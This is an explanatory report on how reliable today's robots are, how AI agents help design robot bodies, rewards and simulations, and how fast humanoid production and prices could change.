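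### Napkins and towels

The start-up DYNA Robotics has some of the best evidence that a robot can keep working for a long time. Rivière and Denain report that its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4% and no human intervention. It folded about one napkin every 100 seconds, roughly 60% of human speed, and made about five bad folds.

In commercial use at a laundry, DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The roughly 2,000 failures did little harm because someone could refold the towels. A 99% success rate would be unacceptable for a robot lifting patients out of bed.

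DYNA's commercial work is also unusually uniform, since napkins vary less in shape and fabric than a family's laundry. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, but only 75% for harder items such as jeans.

### Which grades are out of date

Rivière and Denain graded package sorting as laboratory-stage because they knew of no robot doing it in real use. By December 2026, that grade probably looked too low for work of that kind, because the Siemens and Mercedes-Benz trials had since put humanoids into working factories, though they handled crates and brackets instead of parcels.

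Robots can now sometimes close a trash bag, but it isn't clear that this earns them a higher grade for taking out the trash. As of February, no robot had done it. In July, a humanoid running DeepMind's previous model tied a bag 44% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The robot would still have to lift the bag out of the bin, carry it outside and do all of this reliably.

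The grade for tidying a bedroom still seems about right. Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes gave much better evidence that a robot can work in a new bedroom, but the robot failed too often to earn a higher grade. In cooking, the main ability robots lacked was learning new recipes, and Physical Intelligence's air-fryer experiment brought them only a little closer to it.

Sunday Robotics' results suggest that folding is now the part of household laundry that robots do best. But Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole process, from carrying and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them.

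Headline failure rates are a poor guide to how fast household robots are improving. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. In September, Figure's robot had a 44% failure rate, but Figure tested it on only three chores, which the company chose itself. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that robots halved their failure rate in five months.

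### How to read a demonstration

A video of a robot succeeding shows that success is possible, but not how often it happens. If a robot succeeds 20% of the time, developers who film ten attempts have an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Scientific American described the challenge that included keys and peanut butter as beaten within months, but Physical Intelligence's robots had an average success rate of about 52% on the challenge's tasks, according to Rivière and Denain.

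A long, uncut recording is better evidence of a robot's reliability and speed than an edited or sped-up video. Figure showed a humanoid sorting packages for an hour without a cut, and viewers could see that it was right more than 95% of the time and took about four times as long as a human worker. Many other videos are sped up, by as much as ten times, and sometimes the speed changes partway through.

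How much people helped the robot also matters. A person may be steering it, as seems to have happened when 1X's humanoid Neo watered plants. People may also have done the hard part beforehand, such as peeling and cutting the ingredients that Zippy's cooking robots fry.

A robot's success can also depend on whether it has practised with the same objects. In Physical Intelligence's demonstrations, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspected that it had trained on those particular locks. They advise readers not to assume that a skill transfers to new objects or places unless the developers show that it does.

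A video of a robot can mislead viewers by ending too soon. At Beijing's robot games in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. It then failed to stop and crashed into a padded barrier (Asséo, 2026, *The jagged frontier gets a body*), which a clip ending at the finishing line would not have shown.

Published success rates need to be read with similar care, because two tests with the same name can differ. DeepMind's July model scored 32% on a dustpan task, but in November the company reported that its earlier baseline scored 0% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Either the tasks or the models must have been different.

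If a robot succeeds *n* times in a row, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Twenty straight successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 15%. Establishing 99.9% reliability at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 successes in a row, or 25 hours of work at 120 picks an hour.

### Self-driving cars and the last fraction of a percent

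Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from mostly reliable to reliable enough to operate without a driver. In 1995, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Twenty-five years later, in October 2020, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix.

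Much of the later progress in self-driving cars was in reducing rare failures. In Google's first report to California's regulator, covering the period to November 2015, test drivers had taken over about once every 1,200 miles. In 2020 Waymo reported one takeover every 30,000 miles. For five-mile trips, the rate fell from one takeover in about 250 trips to one in 6,000. The comparison is rough because companies had some discretion over which takeovers to report and did not always test on the same roads.

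Proving that such a car is safe also takes a long time. American drivers have roughly 1.25 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles, so by the statistical rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to show a difference in their rate. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than people would have had on the same roads. In early 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week.

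Waymo made its cars reliable partly by limiting what they had to handle. They operate only in areas the company has chosen and mapped, and when the software cannot confidently determine what to do, it can request advice from a person in a remote centre. Amazon's robotic warehouse arm relies on the same two measures.

Pessimists about robots can point out that the last 2% took self-driving cars a quarter of a century, even though driving mostly means avoiding contact and roads follow common rules. If robots reduced their failures as fast as Waymo did between 2015 and 2020, they would need nearly six years to get from 96% success to 99.9%. But those cars used older AI, and many robot jobs need far less reliability than driving. Laundries, for example, already use a robot that gets one towel in a hundred wrong. Self-driving cars are a better guide to work in which one mistake can injure somebody,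 such as nursing or cooking around children.

### When slowness matters

Robots usually take three to ten times as long as people to handle objects, according to Rivière and Denain, who argue that long hours can make up for this. A robot that works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works 140 hours, compared with about 40 for a person, so it can match the person's weekly output if it takes up to 3.5 times as long per task. Figure's package sorter, at a quarter of human speed, would do the equivalent of 35 hours of human work in that week, and a robot at a tenth of human speed would do 14.

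Vulcan picks items at close to human speed, so it gets more done in a day than a person working a single shift. DYNA's napkin-folding robot worked at 60% of human speed, but in its 24-hour run it did as much as a person would in over 14 hours.

Working longer hours can't make up for a robot's slowness when something else sets the pace. A conveyor belt keeps moving, food keeps cooking, and a patient who needs the toilet can't wait until night. Several slow robots can share the work along a conveyor belt, but not at one frying pan. By contrast, Rivière and Denain suggest that a household robot that works while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person without losing any value.

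This advantage depends on the robot working by itself. If every failed pick stops a robot until somebody comes, a robot that makes 120 picks an hour with a 99% success rate has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of working through an eight-hour night without stopping. The chance rises to 38% with a 99.9% success rate and 91% with 99.99%. DYNA's robot could run for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate because it could go on to the next napkin after folding one badly.

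## How AI helps to design better robots

Weak fingers, parts that wear out and unreliable controllers are engineering problems, so AI could help to solve them without controlling a robot itself. By late 2026, AI systems had successfully designed robot bodies, set up the training of controllers and run experiments on test robots, but mostly with small robots or single skills, and people still built the machines.

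### Searching for a better body

A program can design a robot by trial and error. It generates a body, simulates it doing a task, scores the result, then changes the body and repeats the test. To design a gripper for mugs, the program might score each candidate by how many of 100 simulated mugs it lifts, then lengthen or shorten the fingers of the best ones.

*Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) traces the automatic design of bodies together with their controllers to Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s. Each creature was made of jointed blocks, and a simulated genome determined both the blocks and the network that moved them. The best fifth of about 300 creatures survived each round and produced offspring with random changes. Within 100 rounds and up to 30,000 tested bodies, Sims had creatures that hopped, crawled or swam like snakes.

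This kind of search exploits any flaw in the score or the simulation. A creature scored on speed could do well by falling over, so Sims let each one settle on the ground before its test began. Creatures could also score well by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. That hardly matters for an animation, but a robot body that depends on such an error will fail once somebody builds it.

Random changes also waste effort, since most of them make a body worse. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, used a simulator that can calculate how a small change to any part of the body would affect the robot's speed. If *x* stands for all the adjustable numbers in the design and *v* for the speed, each revision is roughly

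*x*_new = *x* + *η* ∇*v*(*x*),

where ∇*v* lists the effect of each number on the speed and *η* sets the size of the change. The design began as a block of 20 by 14 cm with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. Nine revisions later, after less than 30 seconds on a laptop, it had legs and moved half its own length every second.

The researchers then cast the design in silicone and drove it with air pressure, and it moved significantly faster than a robot with an unimproved body. But they had to coat the robot and the floor in cornstarch to match the simulated friction, and they used rails to keep it straight. They optimised the design only for speed. They also warn that the method may not extend easily to metal parts and rotary motors, which most working robots use.

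### Improving the body and the controller together

A robot's body can score badly just because its controller does not suit it. If a program lengthens a robot's fingers but keeps the old controller, the hand may overshoot every mug, even though with some practice it would work better than the old one. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) describes one remedy from earlier research, which is to let the controller adapt to a new body before comparing that body with others.

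For a body *G* and a controller *π*, let *J*(*π*, *G*) be the average total reward. The designer is looking for

max over *G* of [ max over *π* of *J*(*π*, *G*) ],

which means finding the best controller for each body and then choosing the body that does best with its own controller. This is expensive. At two hours of training per hand, comparing 2,000 hands would take 4,000 hours if the computer trained them one at a time.

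In *House of Dextra*, Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the training for each new design by first training shared controllers on thousands of randomly generated hands. Each controller receives a description of the hand as well as the joint positions, so it can operate a new design without training from scratch. Their program tested 40 designs in each of 50 rounds to find a hand that could keep turning an object in its grasp. The best design had three fingers in a symmetrical ring.

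The team 3D-printed this three-fingered hand and three others and tested them on 17 unfamiliar objects, without cameras or touch sensors. The three-fingered hand turned 15 of the objects, while a humanlike hand with five fingers turned three. The simulation had predicted that the humanlike hand would do worse, so the search was a useful guide to the real machines. For grasping, however, the best designs had five fingers. Each design was for a single task, and a kitchen robot needs a hand that can both turn and grasp objects.

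### Language models as designers

A search program explores the design space its programmers define, while a language model can start from a request in ordinary words and draw on general knowledge of machines. It writes computer-aided design (CAD) files, which specify the exact shape of every part. *Lang2Morph* (2025) used a language model to turn requests, such as one for a hand that operates a screwdriver, into designs, and produced physical prototypes of some.

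*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well four OpenAI models could design a small robot gorilla. Each model received a picture, the tasks the robot should do, CAD files of available motors and examples of how to assemble them. The researchers then ran 23 computer checks on each design, such as whether the screws fit, the cables had room to bend and the motors were strong enough. GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15 checks, while those of three earlier models passed between four and six.

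Astra's gorilla design failed eight checks, compared with 17 for the best of the older designs. That is a large improvement, although one design per model is a small sample. People corrected the remaining faults in Astra's design, 3D-printed the parts and assembled them with eight motors. Controllers trained in simulation then made the real robot walk and wave.

Language models have also designed less conventional machines, such as continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk. In *Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised each design using a simulator's reports on how it behaved and comments from people. The team built three of the designs, and all three completed their task.

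Hands are harder, because many small contacts have to work in sequence. For Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Task2Hand*, a coding agent produced 74 candidates for a hand that turns objects in both directions. Each candidate had to pass up to seven tests, with the cheap ones mostly first. The reason for this order is a simple sum. If test *k* costs *c*ₖ and a candidate that reaches it passes with probability *q*ₖ, the expected cost of screening one candidate is

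*c*₁ + *q*₁*c*₂ + *q*₁*q*₂*c*₃ + …

Suppose a collision check takes one minute and rejects half the designs, and a training run takes 600 minutes. Evaluating a design then takes 301 minutes on average if the collision check comes first, and at least 600 if training comes first.

The agent worked alone until improving one ability would harm another, or until it ran out of useful changes. It then offered a person up to three options. The final hand has four fingers and 16 motorised joints. The team made a prototype, but the following success rates come from simulation. With a six-sided block, the hand succeeded in 45.6% of attempts, compared with 37.3% for the LEAP hand, a widely used research design. With a cylinder, it succeeded in 70.8%, compared with 51.6% for the LEAP hand. The comparison favours the new hand because the agent designed it specifically for this task.

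### Designs that look right and do not work

A CAD model can look convincing even if the machine would jam. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches, coin sorters and alarm clocks. An AI agent had three hours to design each one, and a physics simulation checked whether the design worked. A winch, for example, had to lift a load, hold it, release it and lock again.

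Four leading models solved 34 of the 46 tasks between them. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four scored lowest on mechanisms that depend heavily on contact, such as those with parts that slide, catch or lock. Contact is also the main difficulty in robot hands, so success with simpler machinery may not carry over to them.

The agents did much better when they received detailed results from physical tests. Astra solved 22 tasks with this feedback, compared with 8 in a simpler workflow. Grok 4.6 solved 36 when it could make up to eight attempts and read the records of earlier ones. These agents evidently need to test and revise their designs, as human engineers do, and can make good use of a simulator.

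*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a wider test of 30 systems on 200 objects, from furniture to laboratory instruments. The leading models almost always produced sound structures but often left out working parts or chose joints that did not move correctly. Models did better when told which parts the object needed and how those parts should move, so some failures came from not working out what a vague request required.

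### Writing the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a poorly chosen one teaches the wrong behaviour. Engineers usually combine several measurements, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, each with a weight:

*R* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ.

For turning on a tap, *c*₁ might measure how close the hand is to the handle and *c*₂ how far the handle has turned. If *w*₁ is too large, the robot may learn to hold its hand beside the tap indefinitely. Engineers often spend days adjusting the weights, retraining the robot and watching what it does.

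Eureka, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023, gave much of this work to the language model GPT-4:

1. The model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task.
2. It writes a batch of reward functions as computer programs.
3. The system trains a controller with each of them in simulation.
4. The model receives statistics from the training and rewrites the most promising reward.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human specialists on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. One of the skills was spinning a pen between the fingers. A successor, DrEureka, also automatically chose which simulated conditions to vary at random, so that the controller would work on a real robot.

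Eureka needed more human preparation than these figures suggest. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka's feedback depended on a ready-made measure of success. Somebody had already written a program to check whether the pen was spinning properly, and writing one for a task such as tidying a room is much harder.

GPT-4 also received only numbers, such as the average and maximum of each part of the reward. *RDA* (2026) instead gives a model images of the robot's movements so that it can find which part of the task went wrong. If a robot never turns the tap, the images can show that its fingers slip off the handle, whereas the numbers may show only a low score.

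Li and colleagues, who built the gorilla, went further by letting Astra revise the movement as well as the reward. Astra first writes an example movement for the robot to imitate. After training, it looks at the simulated result and changes the example, the reward or both. In one case, the simulated gorilla could do a handstand only after Astra changed the example so the legs folded before the body swung up.

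The researchers compared methods on 19 tasks with four robots, and 57 raters scored the results. Astra's full method averaged 3.97, compared with 3.60 when it could not revise the example movement and 2.10 for a Eureka-style method that revised only the reward. Most of the gain therefore came from having an example movement rather than from revising it. When Astra received no instructions about method, it introduced example movements in 16 of the 19 tasks and averaged 3.61, so it could supply much of the method without an engineer's instructions.

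### Building simulations and rewriting control code

Building a simulation for a robot to practise in can take a specialist a long time. In September 2026, according to 虎嗅网, the researcher Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot. Astra worked out where the cameras were, rebuilt the scene in 3D and estimated physical properties of the objects. This produced a simulation in which Guo could replay the robot's movements and study its contact with the objects. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra widely to make simulations and training data, which could speed up robotics even if Astra itself remains too slow to control robots. Guo's example supports this, but a single demonstration is little evidence of how often such simulations would be accurate enough.

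A simulation can be useful even if it is inexact. In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent tested ways of controlling a robot in a rough simulation and kept those that worked under many conditions. The agent then needed only ten minutes on the real robot to learn skills such as folding a towel and scanning a barcode, without any human demonstrations.

Agents can also improve a robot by rewriting the program that controls it, without a training run. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a model analyzes one attempt, identifies what went wrong and changes the code before the next, whereas Eureka has to train whole controllers each time it revises a reward. Rewriting code takes much less compute and time, but reinforcement learning can produce better performance on tasks that benefit from extensive practice.

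An agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed at some tasks by luck, so a rising success rate does not prove that it is learning. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated luck from learning by comparing one long session with three short ones that each started afresh and together took the same time. Models that usually succeeded early did just as well in the short sessions. On harder tasks, the long session could be far better because a short one ended before the first success.

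The researchers also let agents save useful code and notes for later tasks. On 105 difficult simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from 30.1% to 51.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 46.9% to 42.4% when it used its own saved material but rose to 60.6% when it used another model's. Agents can therefore pass both engineering knowledge and mistakes to one another.

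With a real robot, the agents' success during practice did not reliably predict their success in new scenes. The agents practised on scenes they had reset themselves, and people then arranged ten new scenes to test them. Astra's finished programs succeeded 41% of the time in these. When Astra instead chose each action during the test, it succeeded 88% of the time, but a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes instead of 3.8.

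### Running experiments on real robots

Researchers who train robots also have to examine failures, choose the next experiment, restart crashed jobs and remember what has already failed. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) assigns this work to an AI agent. One safeguard links each test score to the exact version of the controller tested, and discards the score whenever the agent retrains that controller. Otherwise, the agent could plan its next experiment around a skill the robot no longer has.

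In June, *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) described the most complete demonstration, a laboratory of eight two-armed robots at NVIDIA. People first help a coding agent prepare each task by limiting where the robot may move and showing the agent a few minutes of successes and failures. The agent writes one program that recognises success and another that puts the objects back for the next attempt.

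After that, the agents work without people. They read research papers, change the training method, run it on the robots and study the recordings. They can combine imitation learning, reinforcement learning and ordinary code, and copy improvements from one another. The resulting controllers reached a 99% success rate at pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins into a box and cutting a cable tie.

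The 99% figure allows up to eight retries per attempt, so the robot may get fewer than 99 in 100 pins into their holes on the first try. If the tries were independent, a robot could reach 99% while succeeding less than half the time on each try.

Using eight robots instead of one made the research only roughly two and a half times as fast. The time fell from about five hours to two for the T-shaped block, and from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes for the pins. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading each other's results while the robots stood idle, and token use grew faster than the number of robots. Better coordination might recover some of the lost time.

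These agents had a clear target and a program that measured it, but much of engineering research has neither. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found that agents could manage computers and run demanding experiments but could not produce papers good enough for a leading conference. They struggled to abandon failing approaches and to think of a new direction when a hypothesis proved false. Agents can easily adjust a controller until the pin goes in, but realising that the hand needs a different kind of motor requires judgement that the agents in this study lacked, although the study predates the models of autumn 2026.

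### What a simulation leaves out

A simulator is most reliable for bodies and movements similar to those engineers have already measured. A search for new designs is meant to go beyond these, and it favours designs that perform better in simulation than they would in reality. If a simulated finger grips slightly better than a real one would, the search will tend to pick designs that depend on the extra grip.

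Even with familiar robots, an agent that succeeds in simulation can fail in the real world. All three coding agents in NVIDIA's laboratory learned to push a T-shaped block in simulation, but two of them failed with the real robot when they relied on hand-written rules. Friction varied between trials, and the block did not always move as expected.

One remedy is to correct the simulator after each real test. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four coding agents design robots, people build them, and the agents use videos of the real machines to propose changes to the simulator. The system accepts a change only after an automatic check. Each real test can then improve predictions for the next design as well as show how well the current one works, but somebody must still build a robot to get the video.

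Materials are another gap. Fay and colleagues' search mainly changed the shape and arrangement of the hand, and left out flexibility, material properties and motor type. Li and colleagues printed their gorilla in a light plastic at 15% infill, so its parts were mostly hollow. They checked its strength by comparing calculated loads with an assumed limit for the material, without measuring when a part would break, which is good enough for a small robot that waves but not for one that lifts patients.

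None of these projects tested whether its machine would last for years, although robot hands fall short of industrial needs largely because they are too weak and wear out too soon. If a finger joint must survive ten million bends and a test rig bends it once a second, the test takes about 116 days. Engineers can shorten the test by bending the joint faster or loading it more heavily, but the extra heat or force may cause failures that would not occur in normal use. Testing ten joints at once gives a better estimate of how much their lifetimes vary, but does not shorten the test.

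### How much faster a design cycle can become

Suppose a team needs 30 days for each version of a robot: 20 for software work, such as design, simulation and programming, and ten for building and testing. If AI makes the software work *a* times as fast, the speed-up of the whole cycle is

speed-up = 30 / (20/*a* + 10).

However large *a* becomes, the ten days of building and testing remain, so the cycle can speed up at most threefold.

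| Change | Software (days) | Building and testing (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 1× |
| Software work ten times as fast | 2 | 10 | 2.5× |
| Software work instant | 0 | 10 | 3× |
| Software work instant, building and testing halved | 0 | 5 | 6× |
| Software work instant, building and testing in one day | 0 | 1 | 30× |

Once the software work is fast, almost all further time savings have to come from building and testing the robot. Making the software work 20 times as fast instead of 10 would save one day, while halving the time for building and testing would save five.

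*House of Dextra* reports that searching for one hand design and training its controller took 6.5 hours, 3D printing took 12, assembly 0.8 and the transfer to the real robot 2, or about 21 hours in total. Making the search and training instant would make this cycle only 1.4 times as fast. If the team also divided the printing evenly among four printers, the total would fall to just under six hours, making the cycle about 3.7 times as fast as it was originally. The silicone robot of 2023 is a more extreme case, since designing it took less than 30 seconds and nearly all the remaining time went into making and testing it.

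Several things could shorten the physical part:

- Standard motors and joints save the wait for custom parts.
- More printers and test stations let a team build and test several designs at once.
- Robots that reset their own experiments can test overnight.
- Automatic assembly could remove more of the manual work, though *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that even its simple two-fingered designs still needed some manual steps.

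The threefold limit also assumes that the team builds as many versions as before. If a robot normally takes six versions of 30 days each, development takes 180 days. Instant software work cuts this to 60. If better simulations also catch enough mistakes that the team needs only two versions, development takes 20 days, a ninefold speed-up. Building more designs at once can help in a similar way, because the team then learns about ten designs instead of one from the same ten days in the workshop.

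Endurance tests would reduce the speedup. If the 30-day cycle also included the 116-day test of the finger joint, it would take 146 days, and instant software work would make it only about 1.2 times as fast. A team would not run that test on every early version, so AI could speed up the search for a promising design much more than it could speed up testing that design's durability.

### Whether robots could improve as fast as software

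AI has already sped up some robot engineering. It writes reward functions that outperform those written by human specialists, learns some skills in hours on prepared test stations, and turns a short request into a design for a small robot, which people can correct and print. These gains are on particular tasks, and none of the studies measured how much faster a company can develop a complete commercial robot with AI.

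The forecast that AI will redesign robots as fast as it improves software requires much more than an ability to design better parts. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), which names the idea in its title, calls for designing humanoids' bodies and controllers together. In software, an AI system can write, test and deploy a change within minutes, at almost no cost per copy. In robots, only changes to the controller can spread this way. If AI designs a better finger, someone still has to manufacture it and fit it to every robot that needs it.

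Optimists can reply that much of the improvement robots need is in their controllers, where AI engineers already do well. They can also note that Astra passed 15 of the 23 checks, up from six for earlier OpenAI models. If the next models pass all 23, people will have fewer faults to correct before printing. But the checks are calculations, and a design that passes them all could still wear out within a week once printed.

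How quickly AI can improve robot bodies depends heavily on how many physical prototypes a good robot requires. If simulations come to model contact and wear accurately enough, AI could settle most design questions before anyone builds anything, and bodies might improve several times faster than they do now. If each new robot hand still needs many rounds of building and months of endurance tests, controllers will improve much faster than the bodies they control.

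## Building enough robots at a low enough cost

Even if robots could do every physical job, people would keep most of those jobs until there were enough robots and the robots cost less than the workers. Billions of people do physical work, while manufacturers shipped only tens of thousands of humanoid robots in 2026. Wages also vary so much that the same robot can cost less than a worker in one country and more in another.

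### When a robot pays for itself

By Binder's optimistic estimate, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works around the clock.

This assumes that the robot is as fast as a person and never stops. At a third of human speed for 20 hours a day, it does $200 worth of work a day and takes 150 days to pay for itself, before any repairs, energy or supervision. With those included,

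payback time in days = *C* / (*w* *h* *v* − *r*),

where *C* is the robot's price, *w* the hourly cost of a worker, *h* the robot's working hours per day, *v* its speed relative to a person and *r* its daily running cost.

Suppose repairs average $20 a day, and one helper paid $30 an hour looks after ten robots, which adds $60 a day per robot. A humanoid draws about one kilowatt, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts that sets out Binder's calculations in full. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $3 a day. After these costs, the robot saves $117 a day and pays for itself in about 256 days.

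Where workers and helpers cost $3 an hour, the same robot does $20 worth of work a day but costs $29 to run, so it never pays for itself. Robots could therefore be cheaper than people in rich countries long before they are cheaper everywhere.

The cost of a robot's work also depends on how long the robot lasts. Excluding running costs, a $30,000 robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day costs about $2.50 for each hour of human work it replaces if it lasts five years, about $12 if it lasts one year, and more than $640 if it lasts a week. Most existing humanoids are less than two years old, so nobody knows how many would survive five years of hard work.

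The controller must be cheap too. A language model that chooses every movement costs about $230 an hour in tokens, according to Playground's figures from autumn 2026. At that price, no robot could pay for itself by replacing a $30-an-hour worker, so Binder's estimate holds only if robots use a small specialised controller or general models become much cheaper.

### What humanoids cost

Binder's price of $30,000 is realistic for a small humanoid but low for a full-sized one with good hands. Unitree charges about $13,500 for its child-sized G1, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. But McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts alone for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. Morgan Stanley estimates a total cost of roughly $200,000 per robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality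 Check* (2026).

Company accounts suggest that manufacturers are not simply selling the cheap robots at a loss. The Chinese maker AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and earned about $300 million in revenue, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its average revenue per humanoid was therefore at most about $31,000. Unitree, which also sells robot dogs, kept 21% of its revenue as profit in the first nine months of the year.

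### Twelve doublings

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates robot output in 2025 and how fast it had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

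Raising humanoid production from 20,000 a year to 100 million, roughly the number of motor vehicles the world builds each year, would mean multiplying output by 5,000, or doubling it a little over 12 times. That would take about six years if output doubled every six months. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and at that rate it would take about 25 years.

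Makers completed more than one of these doublings in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and forecast over 50,000 for the full year, about three times the 2025 total. The firm counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counts differ because the market is young. For the first half, the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids in total but about 1,000 fewer from AgiBot than Counterpoint did, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

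This growth is weak evidence about whether robots can replace workers. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went into entertainment, research or recording training data. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, about 4,000 robots combined. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend anomalous for this reason and trust the slower trend for four-legged robots more. Demand would be much greater for a robot that reliably paid for itself within a year, but makers would then need parts and factories to meet it.

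### Gears, magnets and factories

The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. Denain and Rivière assume that a simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. Cameras will not run short, because the world makes about seven billion a year.

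Better hands would make the reducer shortage worse. Optimus has 28 motorised joints in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey. Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would cut the maximum number of robots from 500,000 to about 170,000. Simple grippers would let the number of robots grow faster, but the robots could do fewer jobs.

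McKinsey also expects shortages of roller screws, which turn rotation into a strong straight push, and of force sensors, which have to be calibrated slowly, one at a time. Motors depend on rare-earth magnets, and China controls about 90% of rare-earth processing. Suppliers hesitate to build production lines for so few robots, and the robots stay expensive because their parts are made in small batches. None of these parts is as hard to make as a computer chip, and large, dependable orders would lead suppliers to build the lines and make the robots cheaper.

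Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though an existing Western car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. This would be a large operation, but smaller than today's car industry.

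They then suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and might reach 5 to 10 million. Going from 10 million to 100 million would take a little over three doublings.

Past emergencies suggest that such acceleration is possible. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic-rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency.

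### How far prices could fall

Prices usually fall as an industry gains experience. If *k* is the number of doublings in production that it takes to halve the cost, then after *n* doublings

cost = starting cost / 2^(*n*/*k*).

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) collects estimates of *k* from other industries: 1 to 2.5 for various kinds of hardware, about 3 for the economy as a whole, and 2 to 10 for energy. For a robot that costs $100,000 now, 12 doublings would give these results:

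| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Cost after 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 | $24 |
| 3 | $6,250 |
| 5 | $19,000 |
| 10 | $43,500 |

The investment firm ARK Invest has published a *k* of 1 for robots, which means the cost halves each time the number of robots doubles. Going from about 100,000 robots to a billion takes 13 doublings, which would cut the price of a humanoid from about $200,000 to $24, less than its metal alone would cost. A learning curve must flatten as the price approaches the cost of materials. Morgan Stanley is much more cautious and expects a price of $50,000 by 2050, with a billion humanoids in use. Halving the cost only twice over 13 doublings implies a *k* of between 6 and 7.

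Even a $50,000 robot would be cheap enough to replace expensive labour if it lasted for years. To replace workers who earn $3 an hour, a robot would have to cost less to buy and repair, and work faster.

### Robots that build robots

People have built the factories so far, but if robots could build more robots, factories and the machines inside them, production would no longer depend on the number of human workers. Growth could then lead to further growth, a process Forethought calls an industrial explosion. In a review of economic theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if research were not automated.

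Forethought expects three stages:

1. AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces and organises their firms better.
2. Robots replace the workers and run factories that make more robots. At first, the number of robots doubles about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things from the molecular scale upwards, and their number might double in days or weeks.

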